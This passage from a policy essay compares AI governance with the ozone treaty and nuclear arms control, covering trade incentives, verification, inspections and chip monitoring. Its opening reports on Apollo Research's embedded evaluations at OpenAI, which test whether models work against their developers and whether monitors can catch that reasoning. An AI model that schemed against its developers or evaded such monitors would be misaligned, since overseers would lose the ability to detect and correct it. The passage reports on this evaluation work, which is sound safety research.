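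OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The standards are new, but Altman had chosen his own in September. Three safety employees OpenAI has since fired also said they feared the company was retreating from the promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

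The programme could still produce important findings. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators while agreeing that the terms broke Altman's pledge. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but cannot suppress a finding for being unfavourable. However, Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything it learns from an employee and cannot establish independently.

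The announced terms at both companies mainly cover what evaluators can see and say, and leave decisions about training and release to the developer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on those decisions. Apollo's six-person team is due to spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. If the reports are unfavourable, OpenAI will have to decide whether to change its plans and whether to invite Apollo back.

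## The ozone treaty: making it pay to join

OpenAI's competitors could keep training their models during its pauses in 2026. Countries that share a danger face the same problem, because each can leave the restraint to the others. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the best-known case of countries overcoming this problem. Every country has joined, and the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, credits it with phasing out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

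### What negotiators knew in 1987

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage it. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they are stable and don't burn. Their stability also lets them drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

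The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but international talks moved slowly. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, countries promised to cooperate on research without committing to any cuts. Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third, an "ozone hole" that nobody had predicted.

When 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine, winds or the solar cycle had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Researchers were flying aircraft into the hole that month, but they did not announce strong evidence that chlorine was to blame until two weeks after the signing. Nobody had yet confirmed that ozone was declining over the rest of the world. The US National Academy of Sciences had even cut its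 estimate of eventual ozone loss, from about 16% in 1979 to 2–4% in 1984.

The treaty therefore counts as early action, though its negotiators had more warning than Szilárd did. The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later wrote that the delegates chose not to discuss the ozone hole because they couldn't explain it. The hole very likely still had some effect on the politicians who sent them.

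### How the treaty works

The original cuts were modest. Members agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by a fifth from 1993 and by half from 1998. They also agreed to review the limits at least every four years, with advice from expert panels. One panel assesses the state of the ozone layer, and another reports which uses of the chemicals have a workable substitute.

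Members can tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers without asking every parliament to ratify the change. They try to reach consensus, but they can vote if that fails, and the result binds every member. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 1990 the members agreed to stop making CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline up to 1996.

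The treaty also requires members to ban trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined, unless an outsider can show that it is complying anyway.

Poorer countries had used few CFCs and saw no reason to pay for a problem that others had caused. The treaty gave them ten more years to make each cut, but this was not enough for India, which planned to make and use more CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. In 1990 rich countries set up a fund to pay the extra costs of switching away from CFCs. They promised $160 million at first, and $80 million more if China and India joined the treaty. Both had joined by 1992.

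The fund still matters, but its donors now give less. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. The previous three-year budget was a record $965 million, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated that the next would need to be at least $1.23 billion, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

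A ten-member committee deals with countries that miss their targets. A country can report itself, and the committee usually begins by asking what help it needs, but the treaty's members can also suspend its trading rights. Russia admitted in 1995 that it could not stop making CFCs on time. The treaty's members restricted its exports, donors paid to close the factories, and production ended in 2000.

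### The tipping point

No world government can force a country to stay in a treaty, so each member has to prefer staying to leaving. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation in this way, but that the limit depends on the problem. It can be fewer than three countries for some problems and 200 or more for others. He later argued that the trade ban helped to make ozone a problem on which as many as 200 countries could cooperate fully.

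In an invented example, ten identical countries consider a treaty. Each member pays 3 to cut its emissions, and its cuts are worth 1 to every country, including those outside the treaty. If all ten join, each ends up with 10 − 3 = 7, compared with 0 if nobody joins. But a country that leaves saves 3 and loses only the 1 it gained from its own cuts, so each country is better off outside whatever the others do.

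Now suppose that members refuse to trade with outsiders, and that each pair of countries that stops trading loses 0.5 on either side.

| Other countries already in | Join, no ban | Stay out, no ban | Join, with ban | Stay out, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −6.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 4.5 |

A country that joins loses its trade with everyone outside and keeps its trade with everyone inside. If *k* of the other nine countries have joined, then:

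gain from joining = −2 − 0.5 × (9 − *k*) + 0.5 × *k* = *k* − 6.5

A country therefore loses by joining until seven others have joined, after which it gains. Treaties of this kind have two stable outcomes: either no country joins or every country does.

The founders have to get past the tipping point. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only when at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so no country risked cutting itself off from most of the world's market by joining a small group. The fund also helped. In the example, paying each new member 2 lowers the tipping point from seven other countries to five. According to Inside Climate News, the refrigerant market open to non-members shrank as more countries joined, until most of the rest had little choice but to join.

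A trade ban also has to be believable, since it hurts the treaty's members too. With CFCs, members had their own reason to enforce it, because if they had kept trading, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold the same chemicals back, which economists call *leakage*. The ban prevented this as well as punishing outsiders. A similar ban would be harder for greenhouse gases, because making almost anything emits them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that strong trade restrictions in a climate treaty might lack both credibility and legitimacy.

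The theory is convincing, but we can't tell from the history how much the trade ban achieved. Most developing countries joined in the early 1990s, when the ban and the fund were both starting, and members never had to cut off a large country that refused to join. Smugglers also got around the controls, creating a black market in CFCs in the 1990s.

### Good design or an easy problem?

Some people think the treaty succeeded mainly because the problem was easy. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, the American firm DuPont, made about a quarter. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. In 1986 DuPont and the American industry's lobby group dropped their opposition to international limits, and DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if customers would pay for them.

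The United States also had much to gain. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. Even if the agency overstated the benefits tenfold, the United States, which had the most influence over the talks, had no reason to free-ride.

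These advantages explain why rich countries started, but they were partly a result of regulation. DuPont largely gave up looking for substitutes around 1980, when new limits seemed unlikely, and resumed when they seemed likely. The treaty then guaranteed a market for any substitutes it found. American self-interest also can't explain why India gave up its plans to expand, since India's government worried much more about the cost of refrigerators than about skin cancer.

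The treaty's later history helps separate the two explanations. In 2016 members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases that replaced many CFCs. HFCs don't damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties met their first targets and that world HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023. The amendment's ban on trade with countries that haven't joined it does not begin until 2033, so this early progress must come mostly from substitutes, money and national rules. Companies may also be preparing for the ban.

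Nitrous oxide, by contrast, now does more damage to ozone than any other gas that people emit, and the treaty doesn't control it. Much of it comes from fertiliser, for which farmers have no easy substitute. A proposal to add it failed for lack of consensus at a meeting in July 2026, according to the trade publication Refindustry. The members have the same panels, fund and committee for nitrous oxide as for CFCs, so good design is evidently not enough. It seems that cheap substitutes made a treaty possible, and that its design brought in the reluctant countries and made the cuts much faster.

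### What the monitors found

The UN's 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continue. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the hole. CFCs also trap heat, so the original measures may avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050, according to an analysis reported by IISD, a research institute.

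The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about recovery, because it also depends on the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). The NASA scientist Paul Newman estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels. By his estimate, the fall in these chemicals since 2000 made the 2026 hole roughly 9–16% smaller. Most of the treaty's benefit is the damage it prevented, because CFC emissions were still growing when countries signed it.

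The treaty's monitoring faced its hardest test in 2018. Since 2006, countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make foam. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) showed from air samples that emissions had risen by about 25% after 2012, and the samples pointed to eastern Asia as the source. The Environmental Investigation Agency then found Chinese foam companies that admitted using the gas. In 2019, scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the global increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and by 2019 most of the increase had disappeared.

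Scientists could catch the offenders without their cooperation because anyone with the right instruments can sample the air. But the first published warning came more than five years after the increase began, and scientists could locate the source only because they happened to have stations downwind. Members have been slow to fix this weakness. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 they discussed adding stations, especially in the global South, but could not agree on how host countries should run them. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that scientists are losing the ability to track long-term recovery.

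Detecting a problem doesn't always lead to fixing it either. Measurements show more HFC-23, an extremely strong greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product in chemical plants, than countries report emitting. In November, the members responded by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking for more analysis.

The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because the process should consume them. This exemption has mattered more than its drafters expected. Experts had once put the losses from well-run plants at about 0.5% of production and expected total emissions to fall, as Reimann (2026) recounts. The new study projects losses of 3.6% for 2024–2100, which could delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the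 recovery*. The science panels have found a large gap in the rules that the treaty's members have yet to close.

### Most treaties do less

The Montreal Protocol succeeded, so studying it alone gives too favorable a picture of treaties. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties in many fields and combined the results of the 82 better ones. It found that treaties on the environment, human rights, war, the sea and security mostly failed to achieve their aims, but that treaties on trade and finance were the exception.

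The review also compared features of treaty design, such as enforcement mechanisms and complaint procedures. Enforcement was the only feature that seemed able to make the other kinds of treaty work better. This fits the record of the chemical industry's safety code, which had no penalties and made no clear difference to its members' pollution.

The review is discouraging for anyone who hopes for an AI treaty, but it has limits. Researchers usually measure a treaty's effect by comparing members with non-members, or a country before and after it joins. When every country joins, as with the ozone treaty, there are no non-members left to compare. A treaty can also change how non-members behave, which makes it look ineffective. But governments often sign treaties that require what they already planned to do, which can make a treaty look more effective than it was.

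Trade and finance treaties mostly give members something outsiders don't get, such as lower tariffs. The ozone treaty did this too, by making access to a widely used product depend on membership. That may be why it worked better than most environmental treaties, though one case can't prove it.

### Science panels without a treaty

AI now has two international science panels. One, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, produces the International AI Safety Report, which was published in full in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, with advisers from about 30 countries. The report summarises the evidence on what AI systems can do, the risks and the available safeguards, but makes no policy recommendations. The UN General Assembly created the other panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The UN panel is to report every year,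 but its remit excludes military AI.

Neither panel can automatically lead to tighter limits, because no treaty sets any. The panels could still be useful before a treaty exists. Shortly before the Montreal talks, around 150 scientists produced a joint assessment of the ozone layer that gave the negotiators a common set of facts. The AI panels have less political support than that assessment had. The United States, home to several of the leading developers, withheld its backing from the second safety report and voted against the appointments to the UN panel.

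The ozone panels also had a measure everyone could use. They could calculate how much chlorine a proposed schedule would leave in the stratosphere decades later, so delegates knew how much each concession would add. AI scientists have no such measure. The computing power used to train a model is the nearest candidate, but better methods keep producing more capable models with the same amount. A review every four years was also quick enough for gases that last for decades in the air, but it would miss several generations of AI models. Bengio's group has already published shorter updates between its annual reports.

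AI's panels also have no equivalent of the experts who told ozone negotiators which uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had substitutes. Governments could fill this gap fairly easily by asking engineers which safeguards developers can already apply, what each one costs and how well it works.

### Chips as a reason to join

Access to advanced chips might give countries a reason to join an AI treaty, as access to CFCs did for the ozone treaty. Frontier developers need large numbers of these chips, and production depends on very few firms. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest details. Countries that control this supply could offer chips to any country that accepts common safety rules and refuse them to the rest. Like the CFC ban, refusing chips would reduce leakage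 as well as punish outsiders, because a developer without enough chips can't easily take over the work that members have given up.

The closest attempt so far was an American rule issued in January 2025. It gave 18 allies and partners nearly free access to advanced chips and capped sales to most other countries, though buyers could get more if they met security conditions. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. The conditions were mainly meant to keep chips and models from rivals, and China could not qualify by accepting them. The United States has restricted chip exports mostly to stay ahead of China, and a country that expects to lose access whether or not it joins has no trade incentive to join.

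To copy the Montreal Protocol, the United States would have to offer China chips in return for accepting safety rules, and accept the same rules itself. The US government may reasonably doubt that this is wise, because the chips would also strengthen China's armed forces, and China might break the rules after stocking up. This kind of leverage also weakens with use. China has been building its own chip industry partly because of the export controls, and smugglers have moved restricted chips much as they once moved CFCs.

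The suppliers would also have to stay united. According to the account of nuclear exports in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, controls work only if all the relevant suppliers apply the same rules, because buyers will otherwise look for the supplier with the weakest conditions.

There may be no such tipping point for frontier AI. In the invented example, the last country outside joins because the other nine already have. If the United States and China are the only countries with leading developers, a holdout would be one of the two countries that matter most, and it would have a large market of its own. Trade pressure could still bring in smaller countries, such as those that host big data centres, but it would not settle whether the United States and China both join.

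### The missing substitute

Refrigerator buyers wanted cold food and did not care which gas kept it cold. But a company building a more capable AI model usually wants the capability itself, which is also what makes the model dangerous. A weaker model is a poor substitute, especially for a government that fears a rival. According to one of the studies that AI Safety Fundamentals excerpts, the strategic value of AI has no obvious plateau, so countries may never decide that they have enough.

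Specialised systems could replace general ones for some purposes. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can help design medicines without being able to plan or act on the internet. Bengio has proposed building AI that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. If it worked as well in scientific research as an agent does, it would be close to a substitute, but nobody has shown this yet. Companies that sell agents to do office work would still want agents.

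For now, the closest substitute is the same model with better safeguards. OpenAI, for example, requires frontier models in training to use stored copies of web pages, which is less convenient but doesn't require giving up the model. Negotiators could probably agree on measures like this sooner than on a limit to capability, because each country would give up less by complying. If researchers found a cheap and reliable way to keep very capable systems under control, an AI treaty would look much more like the ozone treaty. DuPont's history suggests that companies would search harder for such a method if they expected governments to require it.

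## Checking and communication between nuclear rivals

Nuclear weapons had no harmless substitute either, and a government that gave them up might face a rival that had secretly kept its own. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union eventually limited their arsenals, let each other's inspectors into missile bases and worked together to keep the bomb from spreading. They relied heavily on *verification*, which means checking that the other parties to an agreement comply. Their first attempt at an agreement failed before any verification could take place.

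### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would control every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, starting with the uranium mines. The authority could inspect any country, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

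The order of these steps put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage. It would have to open its territory to foreign inspectors while the United States, the only country with nuclear weapons, still had them. If the plan collapsed halfway, the Americans would have learned where the Soviet mines and factories were, and would still know how to build a bomb. Soviet diplomats proposed destroying the bombs first and setting up controls afterward. The Americans refused, because nobody could then have caught a country that secretly kept or built a bomb.

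In one of the works Hatz reviewed, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame Cold War tension, excessive secrecy and domestic politics for its failure. Fairer terms might not have been enough, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and may have wanted a bomb whatever Washington offered. But any agreement between unequal rivals has to settle the order of concessions, because the weaker side will not give up its chance to catch up while the stronger side keeps its lead.

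### The treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, was openly unequal. It recognised as nuclear powers only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. The other parties promised not to acquire one and to accept inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment by the five to pursue disarmament. The treaty now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

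According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. On that view, inequality did not make the treaty fail because it favoured both of the countries whose agreement mattered most.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. Its basic method resembles an audit of a warehouse. The operator of a plant records all its nuclear material, and inspectors check the records against what they can count and measure:

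material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

For sealed items such as fuel rods, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material should be zero. It rarely is at plants that handle liquids and powders, because some material sticks to the pipes and every measurement has an error. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant processed 8,000 kg a year and measured it to within 1%, a loss of 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs, could fall within the measurement error. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, and draw up the accounts more often at sensitive plants.

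The bigger weakness was that the accounts covered only what a country had declared. Iraq belonged to the treaty and passed its inspections throughout the 1980s. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a secret uranium enrichment programme that employed thousands of people. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the IAEA visited regularly.

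The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that adopt it must declare much more, including where they make equipment for enriching uranium. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and wipe surfaces to check for particles of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but adoption is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

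In 1992 the IAEA's analysis of these samples had already indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused further access, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had 14 years' warning from the inspectors but failed to find a response that worked.

### Nine countries, not 25

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the possibility that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists nine countries that have them: Russia, the United States, France, the United Kingdom, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

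The gap between 25 and nine exaggerates what policy achieved. Kennedy was describing a possibility, and he had reason to make it frightening because he wanted support for a nuclear test ban. Many countries on such lists could have built a bomb but didn't strongly want to.

Some countries had other reasons not to build nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan lived under American protection and would have risked losing it. South Korea and Taiwan started secret work but stopped under heavy American pressure. Sweden gave up its programme partly because a bomb would have taken money from its conventional forces. Libya bought enrichment equipment for years but never produced anything useful with it.

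Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to separate the treaty's effect from these other causes. They found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for the fact that countries with no wish for a bomb are more likely to join. Most security treaties have achieved less, though the finding depends on how well the researchers could estimate each country's original intentions.

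Alliances and American pressure probably did more than inspection to restrain the countries most able to build a bomb quickly. Inspection still helped, because it gave governments grounds to expect that their neighbours would stay without nuclear weapons, and so less reason to build their own. It also forced cheats to create a separate, hidden supply of nuclear material, which takes longer and costs more than diverting material from a power station.

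### Counting missiles, sending messages and locking bombs

The superpowers began monitoring each other's weapons by satellite. In their 1972 arms control agreements, each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, which could count missile silos and submarines under construction. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke one of these agreements, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted this.

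Satellites can't see how many warheads a missile carries, so later treaties added inspections. Under New START, in force from 2011, Russia and the United States could each carry out up to 18 a year. Inspectors chose a missile, the hosts covered its warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the covered shapes. This worked because the treaty limited a few hundred large objects and each side already had a rough idea where the other's were.

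Other measures improved communication without limiting weapons. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the American government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message in which Khrushchev proposed a way to end the crisis. The following summer the two governments set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It carried text because written messages are easier to translate and give the reader time to think. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to explain why American aircraft were heading towards a war zone.

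The hotline cost little and required neither side to reveal its weapons or trust the other's intentions. This made it easy to agree on but also limited what it could do. A leader can lie over the hotline, and messages don't help if neither leader knows what is happening.

Both governments also worried about their own forces. In 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that soldiers could not arm one without a code. But Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that for years the Air Force left the codes for similar locks on its Minuteman missiles set to all zeros, though the Air Force disputed this.

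American officials described the idea of the locks publicly, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would copy it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose study Hatz reviews, found that more complicated safety technology is harder to share. Sharing it requires experts from both sides to work together closely, and each may learn something sensitive about the other's weapons.

### A treaty without inspectors

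The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but includes no inspections. The Soviet Union co-sponsored it while building the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that officially made vaccines and medicines.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from the plant, but nobody could demand to see it. Outsiders understood the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

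Inspectors might have missed some of the programme, because a tank that grows bacteria for vaccine can also grow anthrax, and workers can clean the tank before a visit. The United States made this argument in 2001 when it rejected a draft system of inspections, and added that visits would expose companies' secrets. But such a large programme would have been difficult to hide. When American and British experts visited four of the sites in January 1991, their hosts denied that the work was military, but the experts saw enough to conclude that it was, including a chamber for explosive tests.

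The table compares how outsiders learned of cheating in five cases.

| Case | Checks in place | What exposed the cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Inspections of declared sites | Defeat in war, then wider inspections |
| North Korea, 1992 | Inspections of declared sites | Samples of nuclear material |
| Soviet radar, 1983 | Satellites | Satellites |
| Taiwan, 1988 | Inspections of declared sites | A scientist who informed the CIA |
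| Soviet biological weapons, 1989 | None | An accident and a defector |

Routine accounting alone did not expose any of the cases in the table. It was meant to make the easy way of cheating too risky, so this doesn't make it useless. But to find hidden work, a government also needs people willing to talk, or physical traces that the cheat can't remove. The table leaves out any cheating that nobody has discovered.

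### Good institutions or luck?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The treaties, the hotline and the locks on weapons may be part of the reason, but the history of close calls makes it harder to know how much credit they deserve.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, and the air was hot and foul. According to one officer's account, the captain thought that war might have started and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be travelling on that submarine, helped to calm him. Witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to firing, but if Arkhipov's presence stopped him, that was luck and not the work of any institution.

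A false alarm on 26 September 1983 is more ambiguous. A new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the error. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Soviet warning procedures deserve some credit because they put a person between the satellites and the leadership, and included ground radar as a second check. But Petrov was an engineer who distrusted the new equipment, and he later said that his colleagues, as professional soldiers, might have passed the warning on.

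The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence by itself. No two countries that had the bomb have fought a nuclear war in the roughly 77 years since the Soviet Union's first test. The same rule that gives the highest plausible rate of reactor meltdowns puts the highest plausible rate of nuclear war at about 3/77, or 3.9% a year, which would mean a war about every 26 years on average.

Some philosophers think that a record of survival can be even weaker evidence of safety. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that any observers who exist will find no catastrophe that killed everyone in their past, whether the risk of one was high or low. If that makes the record equally likely either way, people who rely on it will tend to underestimate the danger.

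Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that there is no such bias. Suppose that the annual risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone is either 0.1% or 2%, and that both seem equally likely at first. Then consider the chance of surviving a century:

low risk: 0.999¹⁰⁰ = about 90%

high risk: 0.98¹⁰⁰ = about 13%

If survival counts as evidence, the probability of the low risk rises from 50% to 87%. If people treat their existence as given, it stays at 50%. Thomas's side seems right in this simple case. A woman who survives a round of Russian roulette has learned something about how many bullets were in the gun, even though she could not have observed her own death. The question is harder if there are so many inhabited planets that some would survive any level of risk, because observers would then exist whether the risk was low or high.

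The dispute matters less for nuclear war than for extinction. A nuclear war in 1962 would have killed enormous numbers of people but almost certainly not everyone, so historians could have recorded it. The fact that none happened is therefore ordinary evidence that the risk was not extremely high. Close calls add to that evidence by showing which safeguards worked, and they suggest that the superpowers survived through both sound arrangements and luck. The Cuban crisis came before the hotline and the new locks, so neither can explain why it ended peacefully.

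### The nuclear system in 2026

New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, so no treaty now limits the American and Russian arsenals. Geo News cites an estimate that the two countries held 90% of the world's 12,241 warheads in January 2025. Inspections under the treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, more than five years before the limits expired, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

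The NPT's members met in New York in April and May 2026 for their five-yearly review and failed, for the third time in a row, to agree on a final document. The immediate obstacle was a paragraph about Iran. Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash* reports that the United States accused Iran of refusing inspectors access to sites bombed in 2025, while Iran blamed the United States and its allies for the deadlock.

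In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) noted that a single regional issue had also blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022, and concluded that these conferences should not focus on such issues. Regional issues may not be the only obstacle, since Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran also blocked a modest agreement on how to run the reviews. According to the United Nations account, negotiators had by then removed a call for a successor to New START and language on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons.

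Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that Do Hung Viet, who presided over the conference, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The treaty and its duties to accept inspections remain in force. The failure does more harm to the promise of progress on disarmament, which countries without nuclear weapons received in return for accepting inequality. The two largest nuclear powers now have no agreed limits to show those countries as progress.

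### What inspectors of AI would count

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the most powerful AI systems would eventually need something like the IAEA. Such an agency would need something to count, and most proposals would have it count advanced chips, as the IAEA counts plutonium. Hatz describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which is modelled on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips to countries that don't join.

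*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examined how far nuclear experience supports this approach. Baker was fairly optimistic about verifying AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors have managed. Researchers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's secrets. Governments would have to set up an incomplete system early, with powers they could extend quickly once they had the political will. Iraq supports the case for starting early, since the IAEA already had trained inspectors when the Security Council gave them wider powers.

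Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how a check on training might operate:

1. Governments track who owns the chips, from the factory onwards.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of part of the model that it is training.
3. The developer keeps a record of its training runs.
4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and test whether the snapshots match the record.

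The sample can be surprisingly small. If a developer uses 1% of its chips for a forbidden project, and every checked chip reveals what it did, then inspectors who check 300 chips have a chance of catching it of:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = about 95%

The answer is almost the same for 10,000 chips as for a million. But the calculation covers only chips the inspectors know about. Smuggled chips in an unregistered building would be like Iraq's undeclared programme. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and give off heat, so satellites and power companies could help find them, though a developer might spread its work over smaller sites.

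*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) therefore proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that if one failed, a cheat would still have to get past the others. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The cases of Taiwan and the Soviet biological programme suggest that the human layers deserve as much attention as the hardware. Much of the equipment does not exist yet, however, and nobody has tested any of it against a determined government.

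Getting rivals to trust the monitoring equipment could be as hard as building it. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors, after American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had back doors. It can be hard to tell a chip that reports to an inspector from one that secretly sends data to its maker's government, so rivals would probably need to design the monitoring devices together, or at least let each side take samples apart.

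AI also lacks a fixed quantity like 8 kg of plutonium. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, a project that needs 8,000 chips today would need 1,000 of the same chips in two years, so any limit would have to keep falling. And once a developer has trained a model, a thief can copy it, which is impossible with plutonium. Counting chips is most promising for the largest new training runs and much less promising for models that already exist.

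Some critics in Hatz's review point out that AI is digital and difficult to detect, and others that private companies build it. The second objection seems weaker, because the IAEA has always inspected private reactors. A harder obstacle is that the IAEA got its main job from a treaty that both superpowers wanted. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an understanding of what stability would look like and see a benefit in collective restraint.

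### The channel between Washington and Beijing

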